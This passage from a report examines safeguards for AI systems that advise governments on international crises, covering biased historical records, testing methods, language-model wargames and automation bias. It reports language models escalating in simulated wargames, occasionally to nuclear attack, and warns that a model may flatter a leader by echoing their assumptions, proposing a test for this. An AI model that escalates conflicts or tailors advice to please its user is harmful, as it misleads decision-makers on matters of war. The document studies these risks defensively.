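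A contest could ask a narrower question, such as how likely war is if the leader issues an ultimatum. The organisers could score the answer only if the leader did issue one, and leaders tend to do so when their intelligence suggests that the other side will give way. A skilled forecaster would therefore predict a low risk of war. That would be a good forecast of E[*Y* | *x*, *a*], the average outcome when leaders choose ultimatums for their own reasons, but dangerous advice for a leader without that intelligence, who needs E[*Y* | *x*, do(*a*)].

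A government can use a forecast to prepare for a war even if it doesn't know how to prevent it. But even an accurate forecast of an opponent's next move doesn't determine the best response. In Payne's open-ended games, GPT-5.2's predictions of its opponents' moves missed by 97 points on average, on a scale up to 1,000, while Gemini 3 Flash's missed by 149. GPT-5.2 still lost all four of those games, including the one against Gemini. Its errors leaned towards expecting restraint, which may have contributed to the losses. But Payne found that it often detected that opponents were exploiting its caution and then made another cautious move.

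## Safeguards for an AI system that advises on crises

A safe adviser needs more than better forecasts. Designers have to deal with each fault in the historical record separately, and officials have to use the resulting system sensibly. Some safeguards take almost no effort, others would take historians years, and a few would greatly limit the advice the system could give.

### Filling the gaps in the record

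To correct for selection bias, researchers have to record disputes that never became crises, but a random sample of them is enough. In the earlier example of 1,000 invented disputes, 350 became crises and 650 stayed quiet. The defender looked strongly committed in 450 of the quiet disputes and weakly committed in 200. If researchers studied a random tenth of the quiet disputes, they would expect to find 45 with a defender who looked strongly committed and 20 with one who looked weakly committed. They could then multiply these counts by ten to estimate the missing totals.

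By chance, the estimate for strong commitment would usually fall between 380 and 520 rather than at exactly 450. Even at the ends of that range, the status quo survives in about 91 per cent or more of the strong cases and at most 79 per cent of the weak ones. So 65 case studies would be enough to remove the impression, created by looking only at crises, that commitment does harm. The hard part is drawing up the list to sample from, because someone has to decide which quiet rivals had a dispute at all.

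Fischhoff's *For Those Condemned to Study the Past* explains why people seldom think to collect such cases. When people judge whether two things go together, they look mainly at times when both happened, such as when rain followed cloud-seeding. They also need to consider the days when seeding brought no rain and the days without seeding, both wet and dry. The report quotes the historian E. H. Carr's remark that history is mostly "a record of what people did, not of what they failed to do".

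Drafts from failed negotiations can fill a similar gap. CSIS could have used them to check whether monitoring clauses are more common in signed treaties than in abandoned drafts. However, governments often keep such drafts secret for decades, and conditions may have changed by the time an archive opens.

To help reveal hidden confounders, an official could file a dated note on the day of a decision, recording the intelligence available, the options considered and the result expected. Nobody could edit the note afterwards. In the invented mediation data, recording which crises were hard turned an apparent harm of 18 points into a benefit of 15. A dated note also limits hindsight bias, because its author cannot know how the crisis will end.

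These notes would record what leaders knew more reliably than how they weighed it. Fischhoff's report recounts two decades of research on experts who judge many similar cases, such as radiologists sorting X-rays. The experts claimed to combine evidence in complicated ways, but a simple weighted sum reproduced their decisions very well. Officials may also write for posterity, or leave out anything that would embarrass them if it leaked. At five crises a year, collecting notes on 100 crises would take 20 years.

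### Saying when the record cannot rank the options

Until better records exist, an AI adviser can at least show how limited the evidence is. For each option, it should report the number of similar cases on record, whether the question falls within the range of cases the record covers, and the sensitivity bounds. In the mediation example, it would report 100 crises with a mediator and 100 without, and that "do not mediate" ranks higher only if hidden factors change the odds of mediation by a factor of less than about 1.56.

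The government then needs a rule, fixed in advance, for when the system must withhold a ranking. Suppose the rule requires a ranking to hold despite hidden factors that change the odds fourfold, and suppose leaders in the record chose each of two actions equally often. If one action worked in 80 per cent of its cases, the other must have worked in fewer than 20 per cent for their ranges not to overlap. If the first worked in 95 per cent, the second must have worked in fewer than 80 per cent. Few comparisons in diplomacy are that one-sided, so a system with this rule would rarely rank anything.

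That is the main cost of the safeguard. A minister still has to choose, and an official who gets no ranking from the approved system may ask a chatbot that always gives one. The system therefore needs something useful to offer instead. In the earlier example of ultimatums and talks, an ultimatum succeeds 90 per cent of the time if the opponent is ready to give way and 10 per cent if not, while talks succeed 60 and 50 per cent of the time. If *p* is the chance that the opponent is ready, the two options are equally good when

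0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.6p + 0.5(1 − p)

which gives p = 0.57. The system could tell the minister that an ultimatum makes sense only if she is at least 57 per cent sure the opponent will give way. This uses her intelligence instead of ignoring it. The record cannot supply the four success rates, because it doesn't show who was ready, so they would have to come from specialists. But the minister could see them and dispute them.

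### Testing for the faults that matter

Randomly chosen test cases hide non-stationarity because they come from the same years as the training cases. It is better to train the system on crises up to, say, 1989 and test it on later ones. The tester should repeat this with several cut-off dates, because a system can do well in one later period and badly in the next. The model of political instability, for example, worked well for 1995–2004 and poorly afterwards.

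Designers can also spoil such a test by using it too often. Suppose a company tests 20 versions of a system on the roughly 160 ICB crises from 1990 to 2021. If each version is truly right 60 per cent of the time, and their errors are unrelated, the best version will score about 67 per cent by luck. Someone outside the company should hold the later cases and allow only one attempt.

Testing language models on later eras fails because they have already read about all of these crises (leakage), so they have to be tested on dated forecasts of events that have not happened yet. A common score is the squared gap between the forecast and the result, counting war as 1 and peace as 0, and lower is better. If war follows 5 per cent of the time, a forecaster who always says 5 per cent scores 0.0475 on average, and one who always says zero scores 0.05. Both scores look excellent, so the useful comparison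 is between a model's score and the score from always forecasting the base rate.

Neither test shows whether the system can tell which action works. To check that, testers have to create crises in which they know the answer. They could take the 200 invented mediation crises, where the true effect is +15 points, and hide the difficulty column from the system. The system passes if it gives a range that includes +15 or declines to rank the options, and fails if it advises against mediation. To test a language model, they could present the crises as reports about invented countries, which would also prevent leakage.

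Some of the artificial records should contain no effects. If a system checks 20 useless actions, each with a 5 per cent chance of looking effective, the chance that at least one will look effective is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent. Planted effects can also expose a faulty method, as they did in Signorino's simulations, described earlier, where he knew which game had produced the disputes. But testers plant only the faults they have thought of, so a system could pass every test and still miss a kind of confounding that nobody has imagined.

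### Putting analogies to the test

Leaders will keep using analogies regardless of a statistical system's output, so it is worth improving how they use them. In *Thinking in Time* (1986), the Harvard historians Richard Neustadt and Ernest May proposed staff routines to slow what they called the "plunge toward action". As *A Framework for Foresight* (Donato, 2024) describes these routines, officials begin by listing what they know about the present situation, what is unclear and what they only presume. When someone offers an analogy, they list its similarities to the present and its differences from it. May advised them to keep talking until they had at least three of each.

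Here is how the lists might have looked for the Korean analogy in July 1965, using what officials said at the time.

| List | Possible entries |
|---|---|
| Known | 75,000 American troops are in South Vietnam; China entered the Korean War |
| Unclear | Whether the Viet Cong will fight in large units; whether North Vietnam will match American reinforcements |
| Presumed | Harassment will force the guerrillas to fight; retreat will encourage communists elsewhere |
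| Likenesses to Korea | A communist North and an anti-communist South; an ally that wants help; China on the northern border |
| Differences from Korea | Guerrillas already inside the South; an enemy that can avoid battle; a recent French defeat |

The Korean analogy passes May's test, but the test is easy to pass because almost any two wars share three features and differ in three others. Bundy had written a memorandum on the differences between the French and American wars, and the policy did not change.

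Neustadt and May's "Alexander's question" is more demanding: what new evidence would change a presumption? If Johnson had asked General Wheeler and McNamara what they would need to see by the following spring to admit that the plan was failing, he could have held them to their answers. Staff can also put odds on the outcomes they expect, which makes it harder for them to claim later that they expected something else.

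A language model could list the similarities and differences between a current crisis and ten past ones in a minute, including obscure crises that officials don't remember. This would help counter the tendency to use Munich as the default comparison. But the model could also produce three plausible differences for any case an official wanted to dismiss. The lists are a reasonable start, but someone still has to decide which differences affect whether the plan will work.

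The evidence for the method is thin. Donato presents the Cuban Missile Crisis as its great success because Kennedy's advisers used few analogies and examined them closely. But they did so more than 20 years before Neustadt and May published the method, and knowing that the crisis ended well may bias how we judge the advisers' reasoning. Donato himself says the method does not guarantee good results.

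Green and Armstrong tested a related technique in *Structured analogies for forecasting* (2007). Experts list past cases that resemble the present conflict, rate how similar each one is, and match its outcome to a possible outcome of the present conflict. An administrator then derives the forecast from their answers, so the experts who chose the analogies don't decide what they imply.

| Forecasts of decisions in eight conflicts | Accuracy |
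|---|---|
| Experts using unaided judgment | 32% |
| Experts using structured analogies | 46% |
| Experts with at least two analogies and direct experience of the closest one | 60% |

Unaided experts did little better than chance, and structure added about one more correct forecast for every seven made. Working together did not help. This is some of the best evidence for any safeguard here, but it comes from only eight conflicts, and the result might differ for others. The figure of 60 per cent is also hard to interpret, because conflicts for which an expert can name several familiar precedents may be easier to predict. If so, telling experts to find a second analogy would achieve less.

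Research on forecasting weakens the case for a popular safeguard, having an expert check the AI's advice. In *Value of expertise for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, Green compared 106 forecasts by experts with 169 by novices for eight real conflicts. The experts were little better than the novices, and experts with more experience were no more accurate than those with less. A regional specialist can still catch a wrong date or an impossible troop movement, but a specialist's sense that the advice is right is weak evidence that it is.

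### Several explanations instead of one

Analysts who have to reach one conclusion tend to defend it. In 1984, American intelligence said it strongly believed that Soviet leaders did not see a genuine danger of imminent conflict. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board found in 1990 that the analysts had explained away the facts that did not fit. It added that searching for one strong conclusion encourages analysts to assume that adversaries think as they do.

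The Board proposed that in matters of national survival, analysts should set out every major explanation of the evidence and give each one two weights: the probability that it is correct, and the harm the country would suffer from wrongly rejecting it. The three explanations below are the Board's, but the numbers are invented.

| Explanation of Soviet behaviour | Probability | Harm if wrongly rejected | Product |
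|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda to slow the American build-up | 60% | 5 | 3 |
| A Kremlin power struggle | 25% | 10 | 2.5 |
| Genuine fear of an American first strike | 15% | 500 | 75 |

An analyst asked for a single explanation of Soviet alarm would call it propaganda, and the president would not hear about the possibility that matters most, which is that the fear is genuine. Suppose that genuine fear would lead to 500 units of harm, and that scaling down a military exercise would halve this but do 10 units of harm itself. The precaution would prevent 250 units of harm if the fear were genuine, so it is worth taking whenever the probability of genuine fear is above 4 per cent. Analysts who put that probability at 6 per cent and at 30 per cent would disagree sharply about Soviet motives but still agree on the precaution. This is useful for crisis advice because nobody can estimate such probabilities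 well.

The answer depends heavily on the harm, though. If the harm from wrongly rejecting the third explanation were 50 instead of 500, the precaution would be worthwhile only when *p* is above 40 per cent. The size of that harm can't be found in any record either.

Besides these two weights, the table needs a column for the harm of wrongly acting on each explanation. Soviet analysts filling in the table during the war scare might have put the chance that Washington was planning a first strike at 5 per cent and the harm of ignoring it at 1,000. The product, 50, would put that explanation far above every other, and a leader who looked only at that product might decide to strike first. But there would be a 95 per cent chance that he had started a nuclear war for nothing. If that harm is also scored at 1,000, the expected harm is 0.95 × 1,000, or 950. Scaling down an exercise would score low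 in the new column because it does little damage if the fear turns out to be false.

A language model could help by writing out explanations that a team has stopped considering. This would make briefings longer and leave them without a clear answer, which busy leaders dislike, and the Board thought the practice would become routine only if policymakers insisted on it. The Board's evidence comes from one episode, and it admits that it is confident partly because of information that analysts did not have in 1984. But it noted that the officers running Able Archer had done the right thing by not responding to the Soviet alert, and that they had acted on instinct because nobody had told them what the alert might mean.

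### What replaying a simulated crisis can show

If real crises are too few and too confounded to learn from, a government could simulate its own. HCSS's *ARENA* platform does this with language models. Each model plays a particular leader, using a five-layer psychological profile that draws on ratings by political psychologists. *Know Thy Enemy, Know Thyself* (Willemsen, 2026) announced a study that used it in October. Seven simulated leaders, representing Russia, Ukraine, the United States, France, Germany, Britain and NATO, faced the collapse of a ceasefire in Ukraine while a second emergency broke out elsewhere.

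The study combined four ways for the ceasefire to fail with four outside shocks. In one of these shocks China blockaded Taiwan, and in another a cyberattack hit the European electricity network. HCSS ran each of the 16 resulting scenarios ten times. The researchers chose which shock to apply, so, unlike in a historical crisis, no hidden factor could influence both the shock and the outcome. They can therefore measure E[*Y* | *x*, do(*a*)] directly within the simulation.

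Ten runs give only a rough estimate of how often a scenario leads to war. If three of the ten led to war, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 65 per cent. The researchers can get a more precise estimate by pooling the 40 runs in which each shock appears, but a comparison between two shocks would still have a margin of error of up to 22 percentage points. More runs would reduce this uncertainty at little expense.

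More runs would not show whether the simulated Vladimir Putin behaves like the real one. The psychologists who rated him know what he has done in the past, so his profile has some of the same faults as the historical record. A language model may also understate a leader's peculiarities. *Playing the Adversary* (2026), a report from the National Security Institute at George Mason University, describes a wargame on defending the Arctic in which an AI played Russia. The AI put sustained pressure on the human players. But even with instructions meant to reflect Russian priorities and institutions, such models tended to produce highly rational behaviour that could understate the influence of a leader's psychology, the regime's incentives and political volatility. ARENA's profiles are meant to solve this problem, but only comparison with real decisions could show whether they do.

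HCSS describes ARENA's findings as hypotheses for discussion and says the platform is not a forecasting tool. The study nevertheless ends with seven recommendations for NATO and European governments. Some of its themes, such as keeping the coalition together and preparing for de-escalation as well as escalation, make sense for other reasons, and the simulation adds little to the case for them.

Researchers can test how much of a result comes from the simulation itself. League and Dawson complain that most wargames claiming to be analytical lack proper control runs and estimates of how far chance could explain their findings. They also note that games push players towards action in a way real life does not. A team using ARENA could swap the underlying language model, reword the scenario, or give every leader the same profile. If France still restrained the others with identical profiles, the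 profiles would not be the reason. A result that persisted through all these changes would be worth a planner's attention, though models trained on much the same text may share the same mistakes.

### Prompts and settings that reduce escalation

The easiest safeguard for a language model is to change its instructions. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) tested this in a wargame with eight nations, 14 simulated days and 27 possible actions. One small model, Mistral 7B, played every nation. Each action had an escalation score, from −2 for steps such as opening peace talks to 60 for nuclear attack. Elbaum and Panter varied the temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's word choices are, and separately added short passages to the prompt. They ran each version ten times.

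| Version | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1.0, original prompt | 6.37 | |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Summary of research on escalation added | about 5.9 | 8% |
| Told to think about balancing aims and risks | 4.61 | 28% |
| Told to think about de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |

Telling the model to plan for de-escalation made much more difference than telling it about escalation, which had little effect. The de-escalation prompt also eliminated nuclear attacks, which had been rare to begin with, but escalation still occurred in every version. The effect of temperature may be partly due to the scoring. A less random model makes fewer extreme choices, and on a scale from −2 to 60, a few of those raise the average a lot.

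Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature, but their results are too narrow to support that conclusion. The results come from one small model, and Elbaum and Panter acknowledge that they could not measure whether the nations achieved their other goals. The model de-escalated when told to think about de-escalation, which shows that it follows instructions but not that it can identify when restraint is wise. Testers could check this by adding scenarios in which specialists agree that a firm response is right, and seeing whether the prompt suppresses that response too. Lowering escalation in every scenario would correct a bias in the model only if the model had been too aggressive in all of them.

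### The people who read the advice

Every safeguard so far depends on someone reading the output critically. *Automation bias* is the tendency to rely on a machine more than its reliability justifies, and *algorithm aversion* is the tendency to reject it when it deserves more trust. Both have cost lives. In 2003, errors in Patriot missile batteries' automated tracking and identification systems contributed to two accidents that killed three people (Horowitz and Kahn 2023, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*). In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner after rejecting their combat system's correct identification of it as civilian (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin 2026, *What is Human in Judgment?*).

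Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with the help of a human or an AI adviser. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew most. If this pattern holds for officials, a half-day introduction to AI could lead them to rely on it too much.

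Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Each person first identified a target alone, then received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The cadets were less prone to error from misplaced trust or distrust. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI may be the reason, but say they cannot prove it. People who choose West Point already differ from other people before they enroll, and fewer than half of the invited cadets took part.

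Identifying an aircraft also has a right answer, which an officer may learn within minutes, whereas a president who follows bad advice on an ultimatum may never find out that talks would have worked. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of experiments on how people use AI advice, reports that many of them test members of the public and about a third use no real AI system. These studies show that over-reliance exists, but they are weak evidence of how common it would be in a cabinet room.

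Some features meant to make an AI adviser safer may lead officials to rely on it too much. Research cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varied. A crisis adviser that handles routine questions well for years could therefore make its users less likely to notice when it gets a question badly wrong. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) cites studies that link over-reliance to harder tasks and to more elaborate explanations. Adding a page of bounds and scenarios may therefore make officials trust the advice more instead of less.

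*Show me the evidence* (2026) divides the remedies into those that make people weigh the evidence themselves and those that tell them how reliable the system is. Bounds are of the second kind. The West Point experiment suggests a simple version of the first, in which officials write down their own judgment before they see the machine's. These notes take a few minutes to write, show how often the advice changed officials' minds, and give future analysts the dated records they will need. In exercises, trainers could also include bad advice and count how often anyone objects.

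Officials can also over-rely on a system that only repeats what they already think. In a November essay for Time, *What Happens When AI Is the President's Advisor?*, the political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo (2026) warned that AI may hand leaders back their own assumptions "with the authority of objective analysis". Something similar happened on a small scale when CSIS asked for a treaty closer to Ukraine's interests and got one. A system built to be helpful may carry out a president's request when a human adviser might ask the reason for it.

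A researcher could easily test whether a model's advice depends on the leader's opinion. The model would get the same evidence about an opponent in every run, but the leader would say the opponent is bluffing in half the runs and serious in the other half. Because the evidence is the same, the advice should be too. If the model recommends an ultimatum in 70 per cent of the first set of runs and 30 per cent of the second, the leader's opinion is strongly influencing its advice. As a simple precaution, staff could remove the leader's opinion from the question before they put it to the system. They should keep in any secret intelligence behind the opinion, since the record of past crises lacks it.

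### Playbooks and official rules

Some crisis advice requires no machine learning. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *American Crisis Management for a New Era* (2026), Paul Stares and Jason Ladnier recall that Dean Rusk wished in 1961 for a checklist that officials would go through before launching a policy, as pilots do before take-off. Apparently nobody followed this up. After interviewing two dozen experienced planners, Stares and Ladnier have now written a checklist for the first hours and days of a crisis, along with playbooks for particular kinds of emergency. An earlier Council study had found that about a dozen types of instability, such as coups and insurgencies, caused most American foreign policy crises after the Cold War.

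The checklist seems a clear improvement, and the faults in the crisis record barely affect it. Officials don't need a causal estimate to know that they should find out early which citizens are in danger and who has the authority to act. The playbooks are more exposed to those faults because they draw on "best practices and lessons learned" from comparable emergencies to help officials choose among policy responses. Those lessons come from the same selected, confounded and ageing cases that a learning system would use. An opponent can also learn what to expect from a published playbook. The Council on Foreign Relations makes a good case for preparing options in advance, but the playbooks would be safer if they listed the supporting and opposing cases for each recommended response.

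Official rules require very few of these safeguards. Kahn and colleagues quote two international texts that deal with over-reliance on AI. The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024, says that states "should" train people who use or approve military AI to understand its limits and reduce the risk of automation bias. A May 2025 draft from the UN's expert group on autonomous weapons calls for measures to detect, correct or mitigate automation bias "as much as possible". Neither passage calls for sensitivity bounds, tests on later eras or alternative scenarios.

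The UN draft is about weapons, so it would not cover a program that advises a president to issue an ultimatum. It also may not become binding, because governments have given experts two years to draw up rules without deciding whether those will have legal force, as The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (November 2026). The declaration covers military AI, so it does not apply to a foreign ministry that uses a chatbot to choose between talks and sanctions. For now, a ministry that wants its AI adviser to flag when the historical record is not enough to rank two options will have to write that into the contract.
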